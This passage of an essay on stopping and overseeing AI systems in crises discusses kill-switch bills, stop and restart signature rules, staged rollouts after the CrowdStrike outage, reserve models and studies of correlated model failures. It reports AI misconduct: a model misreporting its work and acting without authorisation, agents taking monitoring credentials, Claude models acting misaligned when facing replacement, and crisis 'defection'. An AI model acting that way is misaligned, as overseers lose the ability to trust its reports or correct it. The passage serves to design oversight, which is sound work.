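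In a crisis, officials may also struggle to establish what has happened. In November 2026, disruptions affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and the broadcaster CNN within days of one another. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) reports that the Trump administration insisted the incidents were not linked. If an AI system had caused one of them, the secretary would have needed enough evidence of that before ordering anyone to stop it.

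The Act also has no provision for a secretary who is missing or whose appointment is in dispute. Other laws name stand-ins, but people can dispute their authority too, as they have at this department. In August 2020, GAO found that Chad Wolf was serving as acting Secretary of Homeland Security under an invalid order of succession. The department rejected the finding, and Wolf stayed in office until January 2021. A company could have refused a shutdown order from an official in that position and asked a court to decide whether it was valid. That decision took months in Wolf's case, when the country was not in a constitutional crisis.

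Finally, the Act does not state who may restart a system or when an order ends. A company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force while the request is pending, and the request fails if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. So if the department stops functioning after it issues an order, the AI system stays off until a court intervenes, whereas if it stops functioning before then, the system stays on. Staying off is the right default for a dangerous system, though it is hard on a hospital that relies on it.

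The bill does ask the secretary, when writing the detailed rules, to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a system or moving its work to an earlier version, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

### Two rival bills

Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and would make the seller responsible for deciding when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study the subject.

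Kennedy's approach has an advantage in a political crisis, because a company can stop its own model even when nobody knows who is running the government. But a company loses money when it stops its model, and a cyberattack could cut off its managers as easily as a cabinet secretary. Paul's objection also has some merit. Turning off a prescription checker during an epidemic could kill people, so a kill switch for such software should switch pharmacists to a fallback they have practised using.

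A third proposal, the Frontier Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would apply before any harm occurred, and to development as well as use. *The Frontier Act* (2026) counts a model that evades its developer's control among the relevant risks, but it excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. After a disputed election, applying that exclusion would require deciding whose activity was lawful.

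If Congress passed both House bills, two secretaries would hold overlapping powers to stop AI. That would help if one of them were missing, but a company would have to reconcile two sets of orders if the secretaries disagreed.

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected no movement on any of the Senate's AI bills. In *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Kennedy told Fox News that his party had "no appetite" for action. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the session ended; otherwise he would have to reintroduce it in January.

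Democrats will control both chambers by then, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto from President Trump, who has resisted anything that might slow the industry, would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. For now, the main federal measure is an accord that six technology executives signed with Trump in September. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as voluntary and focused largely on internal and external audits.

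### Emergency exceptions in the EU

Laws can also loosen oversight in an emergency. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a stop button or something similar. But the Act doesn't apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and these are the systems most likely to take on new work in a war.

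The Act also has an exception for urgent civilian use. Normally, a high-risk system must pass an assessment before anyone puts it into service. In an exceptional public security emergency, or when there is an imminent threat to life, the police or civil protection authorities can use the system first and request authorisation during or after the use. If the national regulator refuses, they must stop using it immediately and discard the results. If the regulator grants authorisation and neither the European Commission nor another EU country objects within 15 days, the authorisation counts as justified.

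The exception is reasonable because rescuers shouldn't have to wait for paperwork after an earthquake, but it relies on the regulator being at work. If an epidemic has closed the regulator's office, nobody is there to refuse approval and the system stays in use. The EU could fix this by letting emergency services act at once but making their use of the system lapse after, say, seven days unless the regulator had approved it. This would turn the exception into an authority lease.

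### A model that must judge its overseers

A model may still be running when nobody can say who is in charge of it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, covers part of this problem. Ordinarily, Claude should give most weight to Anthropic, then to the businesses that build products with it, then to their users. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised this hierarchy, by stealing the model or training it without authorisation, it should withdraw its help and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown or retraining.

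A model that resisted illegitimate overseers would also resist legitimate ones whenever it mistook them for impostors, and such mistakes could be common. This is a reason to design a model that won't resist retraining, even by a thief. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 really involves a compromised hierarchy, and that convincing evidence of a compromise appears in 90% of those conversations and in 0.1% of the others, where it comes from jokes, tests, misunderstandings and forgeries. Only about one in 12 conversations with convincing evidence would then involve a real compromise. In the other 11, a model that fought back would be fighting its proper overseers, while one that became passive would only have stopped work unnecessarily.

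The model still has to decide what counts as strong evidence, and a coup makes this harder. The constitution suggests judging whether someone's power is legitimate by asking whether they gained it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. The Soviet plotters failed all these tests. But a model reading official sources on the morning of 19 August 1991 would have read that the president was ill and that his deputy had taken over, as the Soviet constitution allowed. Plotters usually take control of official sources early so that they can make a takeover look lawful.

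An attacker could also exploit the rule by sending a hospital's agents forged evidence of a coup, so that they all stop work. Refusal is a sound choice for a general ordered to launch missiles, because the missiles stay where they are, but it is a worse one for an agent that schedules surgery.

It would be better to leave the model less to judge. In calm times, a company can choose the people who may approve an agent's work and give each a key for signing approvals. During a crisis, the services the agent uses would only have to check that enough of those people had signed recently. Neither the agent nor the services would have to determine who was the rightful president. The model's own restraint would then be a backup, which is sensible because a constitution describes what a company hopes its training will produce and doesn't guarantee it.

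### One signature, several or none

The simplest rule gives one person the power to stop a system. It is quick, and everyone knows whom to call. If the alarm is false, the same person can withdraw the order. But the rule fails if that person is unreachable and nobody has settled who comes next. Anyone who usurps the office also gets the power, and can turn off a rival's systems while leaving their own running.

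If a stop needs several signatures, a usurper has to win over more people and one official's mistake does less damage, but an absence is more likely to prevent a necessary stop. Suppose that during a crisis each of three officials is unreachable 20% of the time and has a 2% chance of wrongly signing a stop order because of panic, forgery or malice.

| Who must sign | Chance that too few people are available to stop the system | Chance of a wrongful stop |
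|---|---|---|
| The only official with the power | 20% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 0.12% |
| All three | 48.8% | Less than 0.001% |

No row does well in both columns, but stopping and restarting don't have to follow the same rule. A company could let any one of the three officials stop the system and require two of them to restart it. A necessary stop would then be unavailable less than 1% of the time. If each official had a 2% chance of wrongly approving a restart, two of them would do so about 0.12% of the time. This arrangement would cause more wrongful stops, and about one time in ten too few officials would be available to reverse one immediately. The figures assume that the officials' absences and mistakes are independent, which the Soviet briefcase holders' were not.

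The third arrangement requires no signature to stop the system. The system automatically loses permissions when its overseers stop responding, and people are needed only to approve a restart. This handles an absent leader best, because the absence triggers the restriction. It also hinders a usurper, who can't preserve the system's full permissions just by arresting everyone who might stop it. He would still need valid approvals from the people he had arrested.

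He might force them to sign, as the Soviet plotters tried to do with Gorbachev. A delay would give some protection. If a restart took effect 24 hours after the second signature, and any approver could cancel it before then, one approver who was still free could block a restart his colleagues had approved under duress.

False alarms are the weak point of an automatic rule. As with leases, software that is waiting for a signal can't distinguish a faulty cable from a coup, and an attacker can trigger the rule by cutting the line. The first automatic step should therefore usually be reduced operation, as with the reactors at Zaporizhzhia, instead of a full stop. At least one approver should also work in the same building as the system, so that a broken phone line can't prevent a restart.

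The best arrangement is probably one in which silence restricts the system, any one of several people can stop it completely, and at least two people who don't report to each other must agree to restart it. The strictest rule should cover redirecting the system by giving it new goals, new users or wider permissions. Nobody should be able to do that while command is in dispute. That restriction could prevent a rightful leader from using the AI system to help restore order. But a rule that let him expand its powers in a crisis would also let anyone who could pass for him do so.

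### Abuse of the power to stop

A power to stop AI could help the people it is meant to guard against. The Soviet plotters suspended most national newspapers on the day they announced their takeover, and in January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off almost all of the country's internet access during mass protests. A government that wanted to silence its opponents might likewise shut down the AI systems they used to translate, publish or organise.

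The main reply is that the law can give someone the power to stop a system without the power to command it. An official who can only turn off a hospital's AI purchasing agents cannot make them send him money. If the Soviet briefcases could only have locked missiles in their silos, a plotter with one would have been far less frightening. The AI Kill Switch Act follows this principle, since the company would keep control of its servers and the government could only order it to restrict what it was already running.

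The separation fails if an official can choose whom to cut off. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts or users that the secretary had identified as posing a risk, including a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. An emergency order could include such suspensions. A secretary could influence the outcome of a political dispute by cutting off only one side, without commanding any AI system.

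The bill has some protections against this. The order must be proportionate to the incident, a court can review it, and the secretary must report it to Congress. But the bill sets no deadline for the report, and nonpublic information that companies submit is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might learn little about who lost access.

Congress could require that an emergency order cover all users of a model or of one of its capabilities. An order aimed at the government's opponents would then cut off the government too, which would make abuse less attractive. This rule would also make it more disruptive to stop a single criminal with an emergency order, but companies can already suspend an account under their own terms of service.

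Each order could also expire after a week unless a court renewed it, so a government that wanted to keep its opponents disconnected would have to persuade a judge every week. But a crisis may close the courts while the AI system is still dangerous. The expiry should therefore end only the government's order and leave the system off until the company's own approvers agree to restart it.

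## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, staged releases and reserve versions

When someone stops an AI system, the hospital or power company that relied on it still has work to do. An older version kept in reserve can do some of that work if whatever went wrong with the newer one can't also affect it. In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, computers that organisations had deliberately kept on older versions of the security software crashed along with the rest.

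### The crash

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of an attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), at 04:09 UTC on 19 July the company sent Windows computers a small file describing new attack techniques. Computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million Windows devices were affected, or about 109,000 for each minute the file was available. The affected devices made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services, so the disruption was much wider than the percentage suggests.

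Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Staff had to repair many of the others by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were connected to CrowdStrike again.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024 the company added a feature to Falcon that was meant to check 21 pieces of information about messages between programs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Until July, every file that used the feature accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never read it. The July file required a specific value, which made Falcon read past the end of its list. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

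Testing did not catch the problem because all 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st place, and the software that checked each new file assumed that Falcon would supply all 21 values.

### Older versions, same update

Falcon's customers could choose whether each group of their computers ran the latest version of the program or one of the previous two. CrowdStrike also tested new versions on its own computers and then on early adopters' before offering them to everyone. A cautious hospital could therefore keep its most important computers two versions behind to give other users time to find faults.

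But the setting applied only to the program. CrowdStrike's cloud service sent the files describing attack techniques separately, directly to customers' computers, and customers could not delay them. The July file crashed computers running version 7.11, released in February, or any later version. A computer two versions behind the latest was therefore safe only if its version was older than 7.11.

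CrowdStrike had a good reason for the fast channel, since a security program is not much use against a new attack if its updates arrive a week late. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, so companies that ran some services on them could keep those going. In this case, using a different operating system gave better protection than using an older version of CrowdStrike's software.

AI services also have channels for fast updates. Even if a company fixes which model its agents use, so that the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) stay the same, the developer can change the safety filters, the tools or the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that Anthropic trained in about two weeks, without changing the model. The filter was better at blocking one kind of misuse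 but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A customer whose agents depended on those requests would have seen them fail although the model was the same. Before relying on an older model in an emergency, a company needs a list of everything the developer can change without the company's consent.

CrowdStrike now releases each file in stages, first to a small group of computers and then to successively wider groups. At each stage the company waits and collects data, and it withdraws the file if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose when and where to receive the files.

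If the first group had contained 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Computers crashed so soon after loading the file that waiting an hour before continuing the release would probably have been enough to reveal the fault, and it would have delayed the new protection for the remaining customers by only an hour.

### Stages for an AI model

Nobody can miss a crash, but a faulty AI model usually carries on answering. The developer therefore has to decide in advance what would count as a fault. A plan for a company with 1,000 agents might look like this, with invented values:

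| Agents on the new model | Minimum time | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 10 days | Staff can explain every unauthorised action |
| 100 (10%) | 10 days | Serious errors are no more common than with the old model |
| 500 (50%) | 10 days | The old model can still take back all the work within an hour |
| 1,000 (100%) | | |

The observation time depends on how rare a fault the company wants to find. A fault that affects one task in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 tasks. If each agent does 1,000 tasks a day, ten agents will complete 30,000 in three days. Someone also has to recognise the fault when it appears.

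*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI missed a fault in an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The company first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released the update to everyone over a Thursday and Friday. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

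The small trial could not have detected the flattery, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and people tend to like being flattered. A longer trial with the same measure would have given the same result. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over behaviour like this even when the trial results are good.

Better measures may have helped in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse in two areas, deception and failing to seek authorisation, sometimes misreporting what it had done and going ahead with tasks without asking. Both faults would matter more in a crisis, when overseers have less time to check an agent's account of its work.

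A person should approve each wider stage of a new model's rollout, so that it stays at its current stage if no staff are available. But the return to the old model can be automatic when errors pass a set limit, as long as the old model is still running and able to do the work.

### Faults that appear only in a crisis

A model might pass every stage and still have a fault that appears only when its overseers are missing or its news feed is full of war. If such a crisis has a 0.1% chance of starting on any given day, the chance that a 30-day rollout meets one is

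1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%.

Extending the rollout helps little, because it would have to last 693 days to have an even chance of coinciding with a crisis, and the developer would probably have retired the model by then. Even if a crisis came in the first ten days, only ten agents would be running the new model, and they might not face the conditions that trigger the fault. The company therefore has to create those conditions itself, by testing with oversight already degraded.

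Staging still helps if a crisis comes during the rollout, because most of the fleet would be running the earlier model. Over the 30 days in the table, an average of about 20% of the agents run the new one. This protection ends on day 31, and the rollout covers only about one day in 12 of the new model's first year.

The company could extend the protection by stopping at 80%. If the new model then failed in a crisis, 200 agents would still be working, assuming that the older model didn't share the fault. The company should spread those 200 across its essential services. Some staff would also still be using the older model every day, which would make it easier to switch more agents back to it.

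### What a reserve version needs

In June 2026, a US government order against Anthropic's two newest models unexpectedly tested whether many customers could switch to another model. The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not quickly check users' nationality. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, ran a script that contacted Fable 5 about once a minute. Fable 5 stopped responding normally at 9:59pm, and users got an error message with instructions to switch to an older model, Opus 4.8.

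That was a reasonable substitute, because Opus 4.8 was in service and the order did not cover it. But the switch was not automatic for programs like Willison's, so a program whose owner had made no arrangements would have failed. Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July. Anthropic's published schedule suggests that Opus 4.8 had been on sale for only about two weeks, so it was available but not necessarily well understood.

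A reserve version needs much more than stored weights, which are the easiest part to provide. The main expense is computing capacity. Suppose the main model uses 1,000 processors, and the reserve needs 40% as much computing for each task. Keeping the reserve running for the most essential tenth of the work then takes 40 processors. The company can load the reserve onto the main model's 1,000 processors if it has to shut that model down for misbehaving. But if a flood destroys the data centre, the company will have only the 40 reserve processors, so they should be in another building.

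The reserve also has to work with current tools. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists three settings that the company removed in October 2026 from its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models. A program that still sends them gets an error. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes similar differences at OpenAI, where GPT-5 accepted a "minimal" reasoning level that some of its replacements do not. Both examples concern customers moving to newer models, but an agent written for a new model could fail in the same way when it fell back on an old one.

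Security patches are a harder problem. Keeping a reserve model's weights unchanged helps because staff know how it behaves, but the software around it still needs patches. If the reserve and the main system get each patch at the same time, one bad patch can disable both, a risk that CrowdStrike's customers could not avoid. A company could patch the reserve a week later, so that a file as faulty as CrowdStrike's would never reach it. But the reserve would then have a known weakness for that week, so few other systems should be able to connect to it. For the most urgent patches, an hour's delay might be a better compromise.

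The reserve also needs its own passwords and keys. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool, and agents with similar access could disable a reserve before anyone needed it. A hospital might want a reserve from a different company, because a government order covering all of Anthropic's models would have made Opus 4.8 unavailable too.

Finally, staff have to practise switching to the reserve version. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return everyone to the earlier GPT-4o, partly to avoid causing new problems, even though that version had been in general use only days before.

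### A long record without a crisis

In March and April 2024, CrowdStrike released four sets of instructions that used the faulty feature, and all of them worked. The company lists that success among its reasons for releasing the July file. But none of the four needed the missing 21st value, so neither they nor any number of similar releases could have shown whether a file that needed it would work.

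An AI model's years of service can mislead in the same way. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model would defect in a crisis. After a year of good behaviour without a crisis, the chance is still 10%. With the 0.1% daily risk of a crisis, about 69% of years would contain none. If the model went through a crisis and the company saw no defection, the estimate would fall to about 5%, assuming the company had a 50% chance of noticing one.

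Long service teaches staff about a model's ordinary mistakes, which is valuable. For protection against defection, a better reason to choose an older model is that it is usually weaker. In the crude model introduced earlier, the system would defect once oversight lost half its strength. A system with half the capability would defect only once oversight fell to a quarter of its normal strength.

But a weaker model isn't necessarily safe. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, and by September OpenAI had a stronger successor. A company choosing an older model to keep in reserve behind that successor might easily have picked GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigations have revealed a lot about how it behaves, but much of it is alarming.

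The outgoing model may also have less reason to cooperate. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The tests used fictional scenarios, so they are weak evidence about real replacements. Still, a staged release keeps the outgoing model at work while its successor takes over. Keeping it afterwards as a reserve instead of deleting it might give it somewhat more reason to cooperate.

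### The cost of a weaker model

Switching to a weaker reserve model usually means more mistakes, at a time when fewer people are available to correct them. Suppose the main model gets 95% of tasks right and the reserve gets 85%. Mistakes rise from 50 to 150 per 1,000 tasks. If each takes ten minutes to fix, staff need 25 hours instead of about eight. The reserve should therefore take over a shorter list of tasks, starting with those it does nearly as well as the main model.

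The losses will vary by task. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that some users told OpenAI the newer models were worse than GPT-5.6 at writing and cybersecurity research. Although these social media complaints are anecdotal, they are a reason to compare the two models task by task instead of assuming the newer one is better at everything.

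In a cyberattack, the reserve version could be badly outmatched, since the attackers may still be using the strongest models. An older model may also be easier to trick, in which case an attacker might provoke a switch to exploit it. An automatic return to the older model should therefore come with narrower permissions.

### What developers do with older models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of every model it used heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

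Anthropic's reasons for preserving old models include research, users' attachment to them and the models' possible welfare, but not emergency replacement. Its promise to preserve them also lasts only as long as the company, which a severe enough crisis could bring down.

Preserving a model's weights does not keep it available to users. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, and Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before retiring a public one. The Claude 4 models it retired in 2026 had lasted 12 to 14 months, judging by the dates in their names. Anthropic says that retiring models frees capacity for new ones, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number. Keeping every old model running would therefore be expensive, but cost is a weaker argument against keeping just one.

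At the start of December 2026, Anthropic still had 16 models in active service. A customer could use one of the older ones as a reserve, but would have to replace it within a year or so and test each replacement.

OpenAI generally retires models that are two generations old, also to free computing power. GPT-5.6 is due to leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026. Other companies' programs can often use a model for longer through OpenAI's API, where GPT-5.1 remained available after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in March. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises API users at least six months' notice for most models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement, which could well happen in a crisis.

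OpenAI will remove GPT-5 and o3 from its API on 11 December, and TecAdmin warns that it will not redirect requests to a newer model. Versions that customers have customized will stop working the same day. OpenAI says a shut-down model no longer accepts requests "through the standard API", which leaves open whether the company could still run it another way.

No developer appears to have publicly committed to keeping a retired model ready for emergencies. The nearest examples are OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o and Anthropic's current practice of redirecting to Opus 4.8 the requests that Fable 5's filters block. In both cases, the fallback model was still in service or had been a few days earlier. A hospital that wanted a reserve model for five years would have to negotiate one with a developer, or run a model with publicly available weights on its own computers and patch and test it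 itself.

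## Experiments on whether different AI models fail together

A hospital that spreads its work over AI models from several companies relies on them not to fail at the same time. N-version programming, a software technique that dates from 1978 according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), relies on a similar assumption. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

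### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each of the 27 resulting programs passed 200 random tests and was then run on a million more.

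Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, about ten times the 126 or so tests expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

The shared faults turned up at both universities, so they can't have come from a common teacher. Students working separately still found the same things hard. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent on paper but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

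The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and everyone solved the same problem. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The two had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

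In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting still cut failures by about two-thirds, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, a group of three would have failed on less than one test in a million.

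### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

The Space Shuttle's four main computers ran the same software, so one programming error could have disabled all four. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* records that the original design had no backup. Engineers added one partly because they feared such an error and partly because the main software had become so complex. NASA's *Data Processing* describes the main and backup systems as "essentially independent." IBM wrote the main software and Rockwell wrote the backup, each with its own development process, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993).

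The backup could get the Shuttle into orbit or bring it home, and did little else. A reserve AI system with a short list of tasks would likewise be easier to test.

Having two different systems caused a problem of its own. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the scheduled launch of the Shuttle's first orbital flight, astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup and couldn't, so NASA had to postpone the launch. Garman (1981) explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that a very small bug kept the backup from starting properly while the main software was running. The backup also relied on an alert crew, because the astronauts had to switch to it themselves. *Data Processing System Principles and Interfaces*, a Shuttle training manual, lists the conditions that required the switch, such as losing control of the vehicle.

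### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistake. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On the first leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with the 13% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On the second, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

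Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed only modestly more often. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 percentage points to a base of roughly 40%, and a shared architecture added about 8. A buyer who chose models that shared neither would still find that they agreed on their mistakes about three times as often as chance predicts. Different company names also don't guarantee different mistakes. A Google model and one from a firm called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

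Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the resemblance, because models with little else in common can pick the same plausible wrong option. Kim and colleagues therefore also had 20 models rate CVs for particular jobs. They simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every employer had chosen applicants at random. Any sensible employer would presumably have rejected some of that 20%, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap.

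A majority vote among AI models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

This can also be expressed as the number of independent models a group is equivalent to. For *n* models with an average correlation of *ρ*, that number is roughly *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.52 among five models, which made them equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. However, the correlation overstates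 how much the models share mistakes, because it also counts their agreement on correct answers.

Comparing models in pairs doesn't show how often the whole group fails together. For example, three models might each miss two of four questions. If A misses questions 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 1 and 4, every pair shares one mistake, and all three miss question 1. If C misses 2 and 3 instead, every pair still shares one mistake, but the three never all miss the same question.

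*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often all models fail on the same problem. All 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That rate of 5.2% is more than twice the 2.3% that Chen predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would look the same as every model failing. But the result is a reason to measure directly how often a whole fleet fails together.

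### AI judges and similar models

Shared mistakes matter more when one AI model has to check another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, began with a standard measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

By chance, two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they do so on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

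The researchers then had nine models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. The effect also appeared between models from different families, so a company choosing an AI monitor should compare the monitor's mistakes with those of the agents it will watch.

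Goel and colleagues could not show that similarity caused the higher marks, because nobody yet knows a good way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

### Better models and harder conditions

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. If it continues, buying the best model from each of several companies may give less variety every year.

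Evidence from programming suggests the opposite. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. Stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, although several programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. The results may conflict because writing code differs from choosing among fixed answers, so it is unclear which pattern would hold for agents doing a company's work.

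The finding most relevant to a crisis is that the programs' tendency to fail together was stronger on unusual inputs. On ordinary tests, about 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allowed, the share was about 72%, and the average excess over chance was considerably larger. This may be partly because some tests are hard for every program. But a crisis also gives every model hard inputs at once, so a company that measured the variety among its models on a normal day would probably overestimate it.

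### Traits passed from one model to another

Models may also resemble each other because one was trained on another's output. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output and trained a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes said cats. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that this effect largely required the teacher and the student to share a base model.

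*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The internal pattern that encoded a trait in one version of OLMo also fit numbers written by another version, but patterns from one model family did not fit numbers written by a different family.

However, traits can sometimes pass between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Llama student trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. A Qwen student did so in 57% to 80% of its answers. The researchers ran each of these settings only once, though smaller repeated runs showed the same gap. They also cite work in which ordinary text carried traits between families.

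Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student model but vanished when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% without one, not much above the 9% before training.

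A liking for cats is harmless, and none of these experiments tests whether a readiness to defect in a crisis can pass between models this way. Still, before counting two models as separate lineages, a company should ask whether a developer trained one on the other's output. Testing for one trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model could pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one.

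### Shared mistakes and shared defection

None of these studies measured defection. A model usually gives a wrong answer because it doesn't know something or can't work it out, while defection depends on its goals and its chance of success. Two models might miss the same chemistry question because they learned from the same textbook, yet have quite different goals. It is also possible for models that share few mistakes to both seek influence, because their developers rewarded similar behaviour. The studies are therefore a good reason to distrust claims of independence, but they can't show how likely two lineages are to defect together.

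The joint action of about 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack doesn't supply it either, since all of them were running OpenAI's models.

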